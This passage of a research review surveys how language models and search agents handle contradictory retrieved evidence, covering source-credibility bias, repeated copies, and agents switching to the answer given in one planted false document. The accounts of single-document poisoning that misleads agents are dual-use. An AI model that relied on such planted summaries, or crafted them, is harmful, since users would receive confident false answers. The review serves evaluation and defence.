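Newer work has mostly used RAMDocs as a source of data for other tests. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) derives 300 questions from it with evidence in Chinese and English, so that evidence in one language can contradict evidence in the other. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs passages to test whether models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could remove contradictory claims. Models asked to do this directly tended to discard too much evidence, while locating the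 conflicts step by step preserved more of it. A comparable exact-match score for a current model on the original 500 questions is hard to find. All three models in the table date from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better.

### When memory can't settle it

It isn't obvious how a model should know that 1998 is false, and the explanation in the developers' prompt simply treats the passage with 1963 as correct. Most models will have learned the basketball player's birth year in training, which makes the example easier than it looks. The fourth passage, which the prompt labels useless, also contains a clue because it puts him on a championship team in 1982, sixteen years before the false birth date.

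For an obscure namesake, a model may have neither kind of help. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that tests built on public facts can't separate good reasoning about documents from good memory. So they made a test called DRQA from 568 invented facts about companies, such as how much food waste a supermarket chain had cut in one quarter. Each question comes with one correct document and others that are irrelevant, out of date or wrong. A model could recognise the outdated and wrong ones only from their dates or tentative wording.

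On DRQA, all three models tested scored zero without documents, as intended. Qwen3.5-9B answered 17.8% of questions correctly with five documents but only 10.6% with ten. On Natural Questions, the same model improved from 55.0% to 57.2% when it received ten passages instead of five. Going from five documents to ten on DRQA adds no correct document, but it gives the model several more ways to answer incorrectly.

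The proposed method has the model judge, for each document separately, whether it contains enough information to answer. As the model writes, the method pushes each word towards the document that looks most useful and away from the one that looks least useful. This raised the score with five documents to 21.5%. These are small models, and larger ones would probably compare the dates more reliably, but with nearly four in five answers wrong, the method is far from usable.

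### How often real pages contradict each other

RAMDocs and DRQA both contain documents written or altered for the test. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) instead collected real web text. Their test, ConfRAG, has 1,814 questions and an average of 9.58 paragraphs per question from different websites. The paragraphs explicitly contradict each other on 57.2% of the questions.

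That is more than double the share in an earlier study, which found conflicting Google results for a quarter of unambiguous questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study used questions that should have one answer, whereas there is good reason to include contentious questions in a test of contradictions. Conflicts also become more likely as the number of paragraphs grows, since ten paragraphs form 45 pairs that could disagree and five form only 10 pairs. An agent that reads a few pages about an ordinary fact will probably meet fewer conflicts than ConfRAG suggests, but it will still meet them often.

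In ConfRAG, a model must group the paragraphs by the answer they support and cover every answer and the reasons given for it. This is closer to what a reader needs than a single exact answer, since someone comparing two opening dates will want to know where each came from. Yuan and colleagues found substantial weaknesses in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025.

Filtering can also help on real web pages. In a test on 100 questions and their Google results, the graph-based filter in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raised GPT-4o-mini's share of exact answers from 48% to 59%.

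### Six kinds of conflict

Ambiguity and misinformation are only two of the reasons why passages disagree. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, distinguish six, and their test, ContextConflict, has 5,781 examples. For three kinds of conflict, the model has to choose the right answer:

- misinformation, where some of the evidence is false but plausible
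- inferential conflict, where one line of reasoning contains a mistake, as when two chains of medical reasoning reach different diagnoses and only one is sound
- temporal conflict, where claims were true at different times

For the other three, the model should write a summary that includes every side:

- ambiguity, where several people or things share a name
- perspective, where the sources hold different opinions
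- granularity, where one source is more specific than another, as when one names a syndrome and the other the microbe behind it

The table shows accuracy in percent for the first three kinds. The last column shows how unevenly a summary draws on its sources when a name is ambiguous, from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (relies on one source).

| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal | Unevenness, ambiguous names |
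|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 20.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 | 31.9 |

Temporal conflicts were the easiest, probably because many of these examples carry explicit dates. Inferential conflicts were the hardest. Their sources may agree on all the facts and differ only in their conclusions, so checking dates or counting the sources on each side doesn't help.

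Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least accurate of these four models on misinformation, but also the most faithful. The evidence supported 89.9% of the claims in its answers, compared with 81.7% to 84.4% for the other three. Choosing a model by its faithfulness score would therefore have meant choosing the one that false documents misled most often.

### The order of the passages

Yang and colleagues measured unevenness by estimating how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary. They used a small model to calculate how probable the summary was given different combinations of the evidence, then scored each piece by how much adding it raised that probability on average. The resulting verdicts on whether a summary was balanced agreed only moderately with two human judges, about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

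The models relied more on evidence that came early in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first piece accounted for 69% of the total contribution on ambiguous names. Those examples average about three pieces of evidence, so an even share would be roughly a third. If the basketball player comes first, the answer may say little about the professor.

Other experiments had mixed results. Iratni and colleagues found a slight advantage for passages at the end, and in ConflictQA order affected GPT-4o but barely affected o3-mini. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A model can find a fact equally well anywhere in the prompt and still give more space in a summary to whatever it read first. The size of the order bias also varies between models, and it doesn't simply shrink as models get larger. On ambiguous names, GPT-OSS-120B was more balanced than the smaller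 GPT-OSS model but less balanced than Gemini.

No fixed order suits every model, so it is safer to run the same question again with the passages rearranged. If the answer changes from 1962 to 1971 when the newspaper moves above the guidebook, the model had no good basis for choosing either year and should report both.

Yang and colleagues propose correcting the model's bias by adjusting its internal activity. They record this activity while the model reads each piece of evidence alone, average the results, and shift the activity towards that average when the model reads all the evidence together. This improved both accuracy and balance, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide.

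### Whether an answer admits the disagreement

An answer can draw on only one side and look well supported, because many scoring systems accept a claim if any document backs it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check every claim in an answer against every document separately. A language model labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

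- the count score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts
- the ratio score takes, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that support or contradict it, and averages the results

If the guidebook gives 1962 and the newspaper 1971, the answer "The museum opened in 1962" makes one claim, which one document supports and the other contradicts. Its count score is 1 and its ratio score is 0.5. An answer that gives both years with their sources should score 0 on both measures, because a document that backs part of a claim counts as supporting it. In the researchers' example, four of six claims have both supporting and contradicting documents, which gives a count score of 0.67, and the ratio score is 0.38.

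The labelling is fairly reliable. In 93% of 2,293 examples, labelling with Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence. Of the 50 errors the researchers examined, 28 were mistakes in the test's own labels.

They then gave GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B 100 contentious questions with conflicting web pages, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. About half of the claims in the answers had evidence on both sides. Asking the models for balance barely helped. GPT-5.4-Mini's count score went from 0.513 without the instruction to 0.504 with it, and to 0.502 with a stronger version. Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the stronger instruction than with none.

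However, a low score isn't always desirable. The ideal RAMDocs answer gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, but the falsified biography contradicts the first claim, so the answer gets a count score of 0.5 and a ratio score of 0.25. An answer that also presented 1998 as a rival date would score lower. That is reasonable when the disagreement is real, as with infinite scrolling, but here it rewards giving a planted falsehood more attention than it deserves. An evasive answer that makes no disputed claim also scores 0. The score works best as a warning that some claims need another look, and the researchers found that passing the warning to a model made its answers to a separate test of common misconceptions more truthful.

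### Turning disagreement into a number

A model that receives both years in one prompt has no explicit measure of how badly its sources conflict. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, calculate one before the model writes anything. A small model, Llama-3-8B, reads each passage and assigns points of evidence to each candidate answer. With M candidates and e points for one of them, the system computes

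S = (all points from the passage) + M

belief in the candidate = e / S

uncertainty = M / S

Suppose there are two candidates, 1962 and 1971, and the guidebook gets 8 points for 1962. Then S is 10, the belief in 1962 is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is uncertainty. An irrelevant passage gets no points, so its uncertainty is 1 and it doesn't count as evidence for either year.

If the newspaper earns 8 points for 1971, the system multiplies the two sets of numbers together:

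- The two beliefs clash with a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- Each year keeps 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, from the case where one source is informative and the other isn't.
- Both sources are uninformative with a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The classical rule for combining evidence discards the conflicting 0.64 and scales up the rest. Each year then gets 0.44, and the uncertainty falls to 0.11, lower than for either source alone. EvidentialRAG can instead count the 0.64 as uncertainty, which brings the total uncertainty to 0.68. If both sources had given 1962, the uncertainty would have been 0.04. The system answers directly when the uncertainty is low, and explains the disagreement or abstains when it is higher.

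Hossain and colleagues tested this using Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, to write the answers. On ambiguous questions from the CRAG test, 34.8% of its answers were unsupported, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved passages. The share of conflicts it resolved rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, leaving almost half unresolved.

The number measures how much the sources disagree but not why. The system treats two dates as incompatible if they differ by more than a set tolerance, so it would probably count the birth years of the two Michael Jordans as a conflict even though both are right. The formula also doesn't account for where the passages came from, so two websites that copied 1962 from the same guidebook would lower the uncertainty as much as two independent records.

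## Which source a model believes, and how repetition changes it

How much weight a passage deserves depends on who wrote it and whether it merely repeats another. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured how much language models consider each factor when two pieces of evidence disagree.

### Measuring the pull of a source

The researchers needed contradictions that a model couldn't settle from memory or from the style of the text. They took 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of contradictory descriptions, all written as plain tables. In one pair, a woman called Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one table and on 14 August 1987 in the other. When neither table named a source, the models chose the altered version about half the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

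The sources were also invented, so that nothing the models had learned about real outlets could affect the results. They were government offices such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, local newspapers, named individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Newer models have since replaced them.

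The model had to pick answer A or B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. Because order can sway a model, they showed every pair both ways round. They then subtracted the probability without sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

As an invented example, suppose a registry gives date A for Sarah Kim's birth and a social media user gives date B. With the registry's table first, the model gives A a probability of 60% when the sources aren't named and 75% when they are, a rise of 15 points. With the tables swapped, A rises from 42% to 53%, or 11 points. The model's preference for the registry is the average of the two rises, 13 points.

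### The ranking

In tests by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables named a source, 11 of the 13 favoured government offices and newspapers over individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

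The models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation over small ones, and social media accounts with many followers over accounts with few. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers presented the same figure as an article ID, which suggests that the models weren't just favouring bigger numbers. A source's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them any tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one in the experiment, but stronger. In 38 it was in the opposite direction. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, favoured younger people's versions of the facts in the experiment but rated older people as more credible when asked. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore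 an unreliable way to predict which it will follow.

In another version, the models could also answer "Can't be answered". When neither table has a source, that is the only justified answer, yet seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 3% or less. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources made some models more likely to give this answer and others less likely.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

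In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap with real types of source. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan, and unattributed rants. Each document came with a matching source label, usually a web address.

In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. In another, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In both tasks, the prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates in percent. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are now several generations old.

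| Unreliable source | GPT-4o, alone | GPT-4o, against Britannica | Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, against Britannica | o3, alone | o3, against Britannica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 99.5 | 10.3 | 37.3 | 2.7 | 99.2 | 1.3 |
| Fan fiction | 99.8 | 24.3 | 71.3 | 6.7 | 99.8 | 2.8 |
| Unattributed | 99.3 | 11.2 | 46.7 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 1.8 |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica over 4chan, but it answered from 4chan 99% of the time when that was its only source. A model can choose between two sources just by ranking them, but it also needs a minimum standard to decline to answer from an unreliable one, and most of these models seem to have had none.

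The models could identify the better sources when asked. In one test, the researchers inserted contradictory statements about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt into real news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other one, but still answered that it didn't know. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, report a more extreme case, in which models judged proposed answers to logic problems wrong and then adopted them 93 to 100% of the time.

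Some newer models do act on their judgement of which source is more reliable. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) told models about two sources that disagreed, one right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight, and then swapped the track records. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the source with the better record every time, but the swap changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Sol and 33 for Claude Opus 4.7.

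Prompts can narrow the gap. For Qwen3.5-27B, the swap originally changed choices by 1 point. It changed them by 26 points when the prompt restated the facts about each source, and by 64 points when the prompt organised those facts by source and added a rule for weighing them.

### What a source's name is worth

In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the source is a line of text above a table, so anyone could write "Civil Registry" there. The pro-Russian video in NPR's test misled Meta AI in much the same way, by imitating *Le Point*. An agent that ranks institutions above other sources needs a way to check that a page really comes from the institution it names.

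Real institutions can also be wrong, and Schuster and colleagues don't present their ranking as one models should follow. They point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people with little power are sometimes more credible about their own situation than official accounts. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas the models' general ranking would put the newspaper first.

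Models can also give a familiar site name more weight than the content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They looked at pairs of results in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and the model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model selected the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Putting a favoured site's name on the same item also made the models select it more often.

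More accurate information about sources might fix this. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested this with CONFACT, a set of 611 real claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's remarks on Islamist terrorism. The search results included pages from the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency that disagreed about whether this was true.

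The researchers used ratings of news outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check at different stages. About 80% of the claims are false, so a system that always answered "no" would get nearly 80% right. The table therefore gives F1 scores, which here average performance on true and false claims. The models answered directly in every row.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
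| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from low-rated outlets | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages partly by credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put a description of the outlet beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Putting the source's description beside the passage raised the score by about 2 points, while ranking by credibility lowered it by about 3. A reputable outlet's page may say little about the claim, and moving it up can push out a passage that says more. When Ge and colleagues added AI-written descriptions for outlets without a rating, Llama's score rose to 69.3, but using those descriptions to remove pages lowered it to 62.3. It seems better to show the model what is known about a source than to have a program discard the source in advance.

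People aren't much better at judging sources. CONFACT's annotators rated as trustworthy about 70% of the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as misleading.

### One source repeated

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether greater numbers could overcome the ranking by setting a government office against social media users and strengthening the users' side in three ways. The table shows how many points each change moved the models' preference on average.

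| Evidence on the social media side | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

The top two rows contain the same evidence, two users making the same claim, so a consistent reader would respond to them equally. But all 13 models switched to the social media version when they saw two tables, and kept to the government's version when a single table named both users. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, yet it had almost as much effect as adding a second user, which means the models were responding mostly to the second copy of the text.

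The models usually favored a repeated table with no source over a table that had a source but appeared only once. Instructing them to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking.

Repetition doesn't always have this effect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave models reports about invented people and asked whether a claim in the reports was true. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

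| Evidence shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| The same, with a note that all are reprints of one story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Llama 3.2 3B wasn't swayed by copies from a single outlet here, although it was among the 13 models that followed one user's repeated table. The task may explain the difference, because Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two versions, while Metales and colleagues let them reject the only version they were given.

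Copies from several outlets persuaded both of the smaller models, and such copies are common in real news. Metales and colleagues checked 200,000 English articles and found that at least 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet, usually because of news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero is too low, because three reprints of one story should count as much as one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims from one report. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false.

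### Training a model to discount copies

Since instructions weren't enough, Schuster and colleagues tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They used only Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13. The method works like this:

1. The original model reads two conflicting tables, each shown once, and the researchers record its probabilities for A and B.
2. A trainable copy of the model reads the same prompt, and also a version in which one table appears twice.
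3. Training pushes the copy's probabilities on both prompts towards the ones the original model gave without repetition.

If D is the distance between the two models' probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), training minimises

loss = 0.2 · D(without repetition) + 0.8 · D(with repetition)

Training gives more weight to ignoring the repeated table than to preserving the model's other behaviour. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government offices and social media users. The researchers also told the trained model to consider the credibility of its sources.

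In comparisons between a government office and a table without a source, repetition shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points before training and 9.55 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the preference for the government office fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so about 72.5% of it remained. In comparisons between government and social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

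The training preserves the model's ranking of sources whether or not that ranking is good. It also made the model treat two tables from different users more like one table naming both users, so the model may discount a second independent source as well as copies. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that a program that deleted duplicate tables would also have worked in this experiment. But outside the experiment, copies often differ in wording, and deleting them without regard to source can remove genuine support.

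### How much a second report should count

Two reports from the same source can be anything from exact copies to nearly independent observations. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence such reports provide between these extremes. In its test, each report is right 65% of the time, and the correlation between reports from one source varies. The table shows how likely a claim is after three agreeing reports from one source, starting from even odds. It also shows how many independent reports would provide the same evidence, and how many Claude Haiku 5.5 effectively counted.

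| Correlation | Probability of the claim | Correct count | Claude Haiku 5.5's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 86% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 65% | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of the extra reports. Haiku counted three copies of a report as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.01 of the correct count at both intermediate levels of correlation. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, gave the reports too little weight at those levels and stayed close to the starting odds.

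A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because it discarded two-thirds of the evidence.

The prompts in this test stated exactly how the reports depended on each other. Zhang and colleagues also told their models where each report came from, and Qwen3.5-27B gave copies little weight. Its choices changed by 2 points when a report was repeated, by 6 when a second speaker passed on the same report, and by 59 when the second speaker had a separate observation. The better recent models can apparently discount copies when told which reports are copies, but web pages seldom disclose that.

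### Finding the copies

*Data Fusion*, a 2015 work on combining databases, uses the values two sources share to calculate the probability that one copied the other. It treats shared false values as stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. If two guidebooks give the right opening year for ten museums, both may have checked, but if they give the same wrong year for three of them, one probably copied the other.

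Comparing the text of two articles is a simpler way to tell whether they share a source. The program that Metales and colleagues used to find near-copies detected 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A check that flagged later articles with no new names, figures or quotations detected 91% of the reworded articles, but only 17% of real articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

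Detecting copied reports helps even when the detection is imperfect. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed four models one report from each group of detected copies instead of all of them. The share of copied falsehoods the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The method did not help when two outlets had agreed on the same lie, because neither had copied the other.

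Two sources can also be independent for one claim but not for another. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) notes that two articles may share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. The guidebook and a travel website might have taken the Harbour Museum's opening year from the same brochure, but each sent its own writer to see whether the café was open. An agent should count them as one source for the year and two for the café.

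## Research agents given one false document

An agent with a search tool can seek more evidence instead of judging a source by its name or by how often it is repeated. If it doubts the guidebook's date of 1962, it can look for the museum's own records. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents make this kind of check when one document gives a wrong answer and the search tool can find such records.

### The supplier and the trade review

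The test has 100 tasks of ten types, such as finding the latest date that meets a condition, ranking three candidates or adding up costs from several ledgers. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from routine business records. The researchers wrote two sets of records for each task, and either set leads to the right answer.

One task asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on time. With the first set of records, an agent could work like this:

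1. A vendor directory gives Brindle Components the code V-73 and Orison Fabrication the code V-18.
2. Certification entries show whose certificates were still valid on 31 March.
3. Shipment records give the scheduled and actual arrival of each delivery, and the agent uses the codes to match them to suppliers.

Only Brindle Components passes. The second set of records also leads to Brindle, through payment accounts and a record of when deliveries reached the gate. Ruling out Orison takes less work than confirming Brindle, because one late delivery or lapsed certificate eliminates Orison. Confirming Brindle requires checking its certificate and all three deliveries, then eliminating every other supplier.

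The researchers ran each task with and without one false document added to the collection, and kept all the true records in both cases. In this example, the false document was a short trade-magazine review that named Orison as the supplier meeting both conditions. The agents could take up to 100 steps, and each search returned excerpts from five documents. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent. The last column covers only tasks the model solved without the false document.

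| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Gemini was the most resistant to the false document, but its score still fell by 70 points. Qwen3-32B's score fell the least only because it had solved so few tasks to begin with.

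The last column shows that the models mostly gave the particular wrong answer in the extra document, so they weren't just getting confused. Ten of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, where any wrong answer matches the false one, but the pattern holds without them. In one run, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on at least 62 of the 71 other tasks it had solved.

The result doesn't depend on one agent program either. GPT-5.4 running in a different program, MiroFlow, fell from 70% to 22%.

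### What the agent had read

In one GPT-5.4 run that the researchers examined closely, the agent solved 81 tasks without the false documents and 12 with them. It switched to the false answer on 68 of the 81.

With the false document in the collection, the agent retrieved both that document and at least one true record on every task. But it searched an average of 4.5 times per task, down from 7.1 without the document, and retrieved a complete set of records on 16 tasks, down from 45. It had a complete set on 10 of the 68 tasks that switched.

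An agent can sometimes answer correctly without a complete set. Without the false documents, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks but had a complete set on only 45, so it must often have answered correctly using part of one set or a mixture of both. The drop in searching probably explains many of the failures, but counting complete sets may understate how much evidence the agent had.

Three of the failed runs show how different the failures could be:

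- On a question about a laboratory code name, the agent stopped after two searches, compared with four without the false document. The records it had seen were consistent with both the true answer and the false one.
- On a question about company branches, it chose one whose battery storage was under maintenance, according to a record it had already retrieved. The question required the storage to be online.
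- On another supplier question, it had seen by its seventh search that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that Rook Machining had delivered at 12:06 a shipment due at 11:30. The late delivery came up again in the ninth search, and the agent still answered Rook Machining.

In the last case, the agent searched nine times, compared with five without the false document. More searching would not have helped, since the agent already had everything it needed. The researchers picked these runs to illustrate different failures, so the runs don't show how common each kind is.

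### A model of stopping

*DRNOISE* describes the two ways of failing with a short formula. Let r be the probability that the agent finds a refutation, meaning records that rule out the false answer, before it stops. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer without having found one, and δ₁ the probability that it does so despite having found one. The overall probability of a false answer is then

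d = (1 − r) · δ₀ + r · δ₁

Suppose an agent finds a refutation in half of its runs, and gives the false answer in 20% of those runs and 90% of the others. Then d, the overall rate of false answers, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55%. If the agent always searched until it found a refutation, d would fall to 20%. If it searched no longer than before but never gave the false answer after finding a refutation, d would be 45%.

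The researchers then relate r to stopping. Suppose a refutation takes m steps, and before each one the agent stops with probability s because it already has an answer that looks good enough. It completes all the steps with probability (1 − s)ᵐ, so the probability of a false answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

Ruling out Orison might take four steps, such as finding its code, its list of shipments, a scheduled time and an actual arrival. If the agent has a 30% chance of stopping before each step, it gives the false answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The same agent could answer every question correctly when no false document is present, because it would have no false answer to accept early.

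Letting the agent make 1,000 searches instead of 100 wouldn't lower the risk in this example, because the agent can't use the extra searches after it stops. The risk would fall to 48% if the chance of stopping were halved to 15%, or to 30% if the refutation were available in a single step.

The calculation assumes that every search completes one step, that the chance of stopping stays the same, that an agent that stops early always gives the false answer, and that an agent that finds the refutation always uses it. Real searches often fail. If each one had a 50% chance of completing a step, the risk in the four-step example would rise to 92%, even with unlimited searches. But a search can also complete several steps at once, and an agent that stops early might abstain. The researchers didn't measure s or m, so the formula shows how a capable agent could fail this badly, but it doesn't establish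 that GPT-5.4 failed for this reason.

### Never found, or found and not used

A further test suggests that GPT-5.4's main difficulty was gathering the evidence. When the researchers put all the records for a task directly into the prompt, the model solved every task without the false document and 91 out of 100 with it, giving the false answer on eight. Early stopping may not be the only cause, because the model also received the records together and in full, instead of in excerpts spread over several searches.

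*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a system that checked claims in a single pass. The system made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed, 56 of them after receiving all of that evidence. However, the researchers had chosen the document collections to include the evidence, so the system was unlikely to miss it. The most common of the 56 errors was declining to decide when the evidence settled the claim, which is a different fault from believing a false document.

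Other tests confirm that when agents stop depends little on what they have found. *HALT* reported this for two small Qwen models. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents can also keep querying a source after correctly judging its results useless. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. Performance with a failing source improved for every model when the program running the agent enforced the rule, making the agent finish after five useless results in a row. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in response to the evidence without being told to, and it did so only partly.

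The supplier task would need the reverse rule, under which the program rejects any final answer the agent hasn't checked against a record. That would deal with the run that stopped after two searches, but it wouldn't have helped with Rook Machining, where the agent had the record and ignored it.

### What verification prompts recovered

The researchers tried several changes on GPT-5.4. For each change, the table shows how many of the 100 tasks the model got right with the false document present, and the percentage of previously solved tasks on which it switched to the false answer.

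| Change | Tasks correct | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| Told to verify its answer and keep searching | 28 | 69.1 |
| Told to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8 |
| Required to cite at least two records | 64 | 21.0 |
| One set of records replaced by a report giving the true answer | 63 | 35.8 |
| All the records supplied, no searching | 91 | 8.0 |

The general instruction to verify recovered 16 tasks. The two specific instructions recovered more than 50, which shows that GPT-5.4 could do the checking when told what to check. But both warn the agent about summaries that state an answer directly, which is what the false documents were. A developer who doesn't know what kind of false document the agent will encounter should expect a result closer to the 28.

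A rule to prefer records over summaries could still be sensible in procurement or auditing, where the records are usually better evidence. It could do harm when the records are patchy and a careful summary corrects them. The test can't measure that harm, because all of its added summaries are false, so distrusting them could only help.

### Models and people on an invented web

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) ran a similar experiment with older models. They generated four small webs about invented laws, companies and events, with 15,476 articles in all. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. Agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. In one condition, a single false article appeared at the top of the first search results.

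GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models stayed highly confident in their wrong answers.

One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million, and the false one gave $8.7 million. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure.

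The conflict did not make the agents search noticeably more in either test, although a reader who sees two different figures has good reason to look further. GPT-5 made almost the same number of searches and page visits with the false article as without it (6.61 and 6.45), and in *DRNOISE* the number of searches fell. The difference may be due to how much work it takes to find the true answer. A document that states an answer directly saves a lot of work when the agent would otherwise have to piece together shipping records, but much less when several other articles give the true figure.

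People using the same search tool did far better, getting 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. They answered only 50 questions, all from one of the four webs. Each question came up twice, once in each condition, so some people may have remembered what they had found the first time. Shah and Ozgur present the result mainly as proof that the questions have findable answers. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap between people and models, especially current models.

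### Whether the source looks credible

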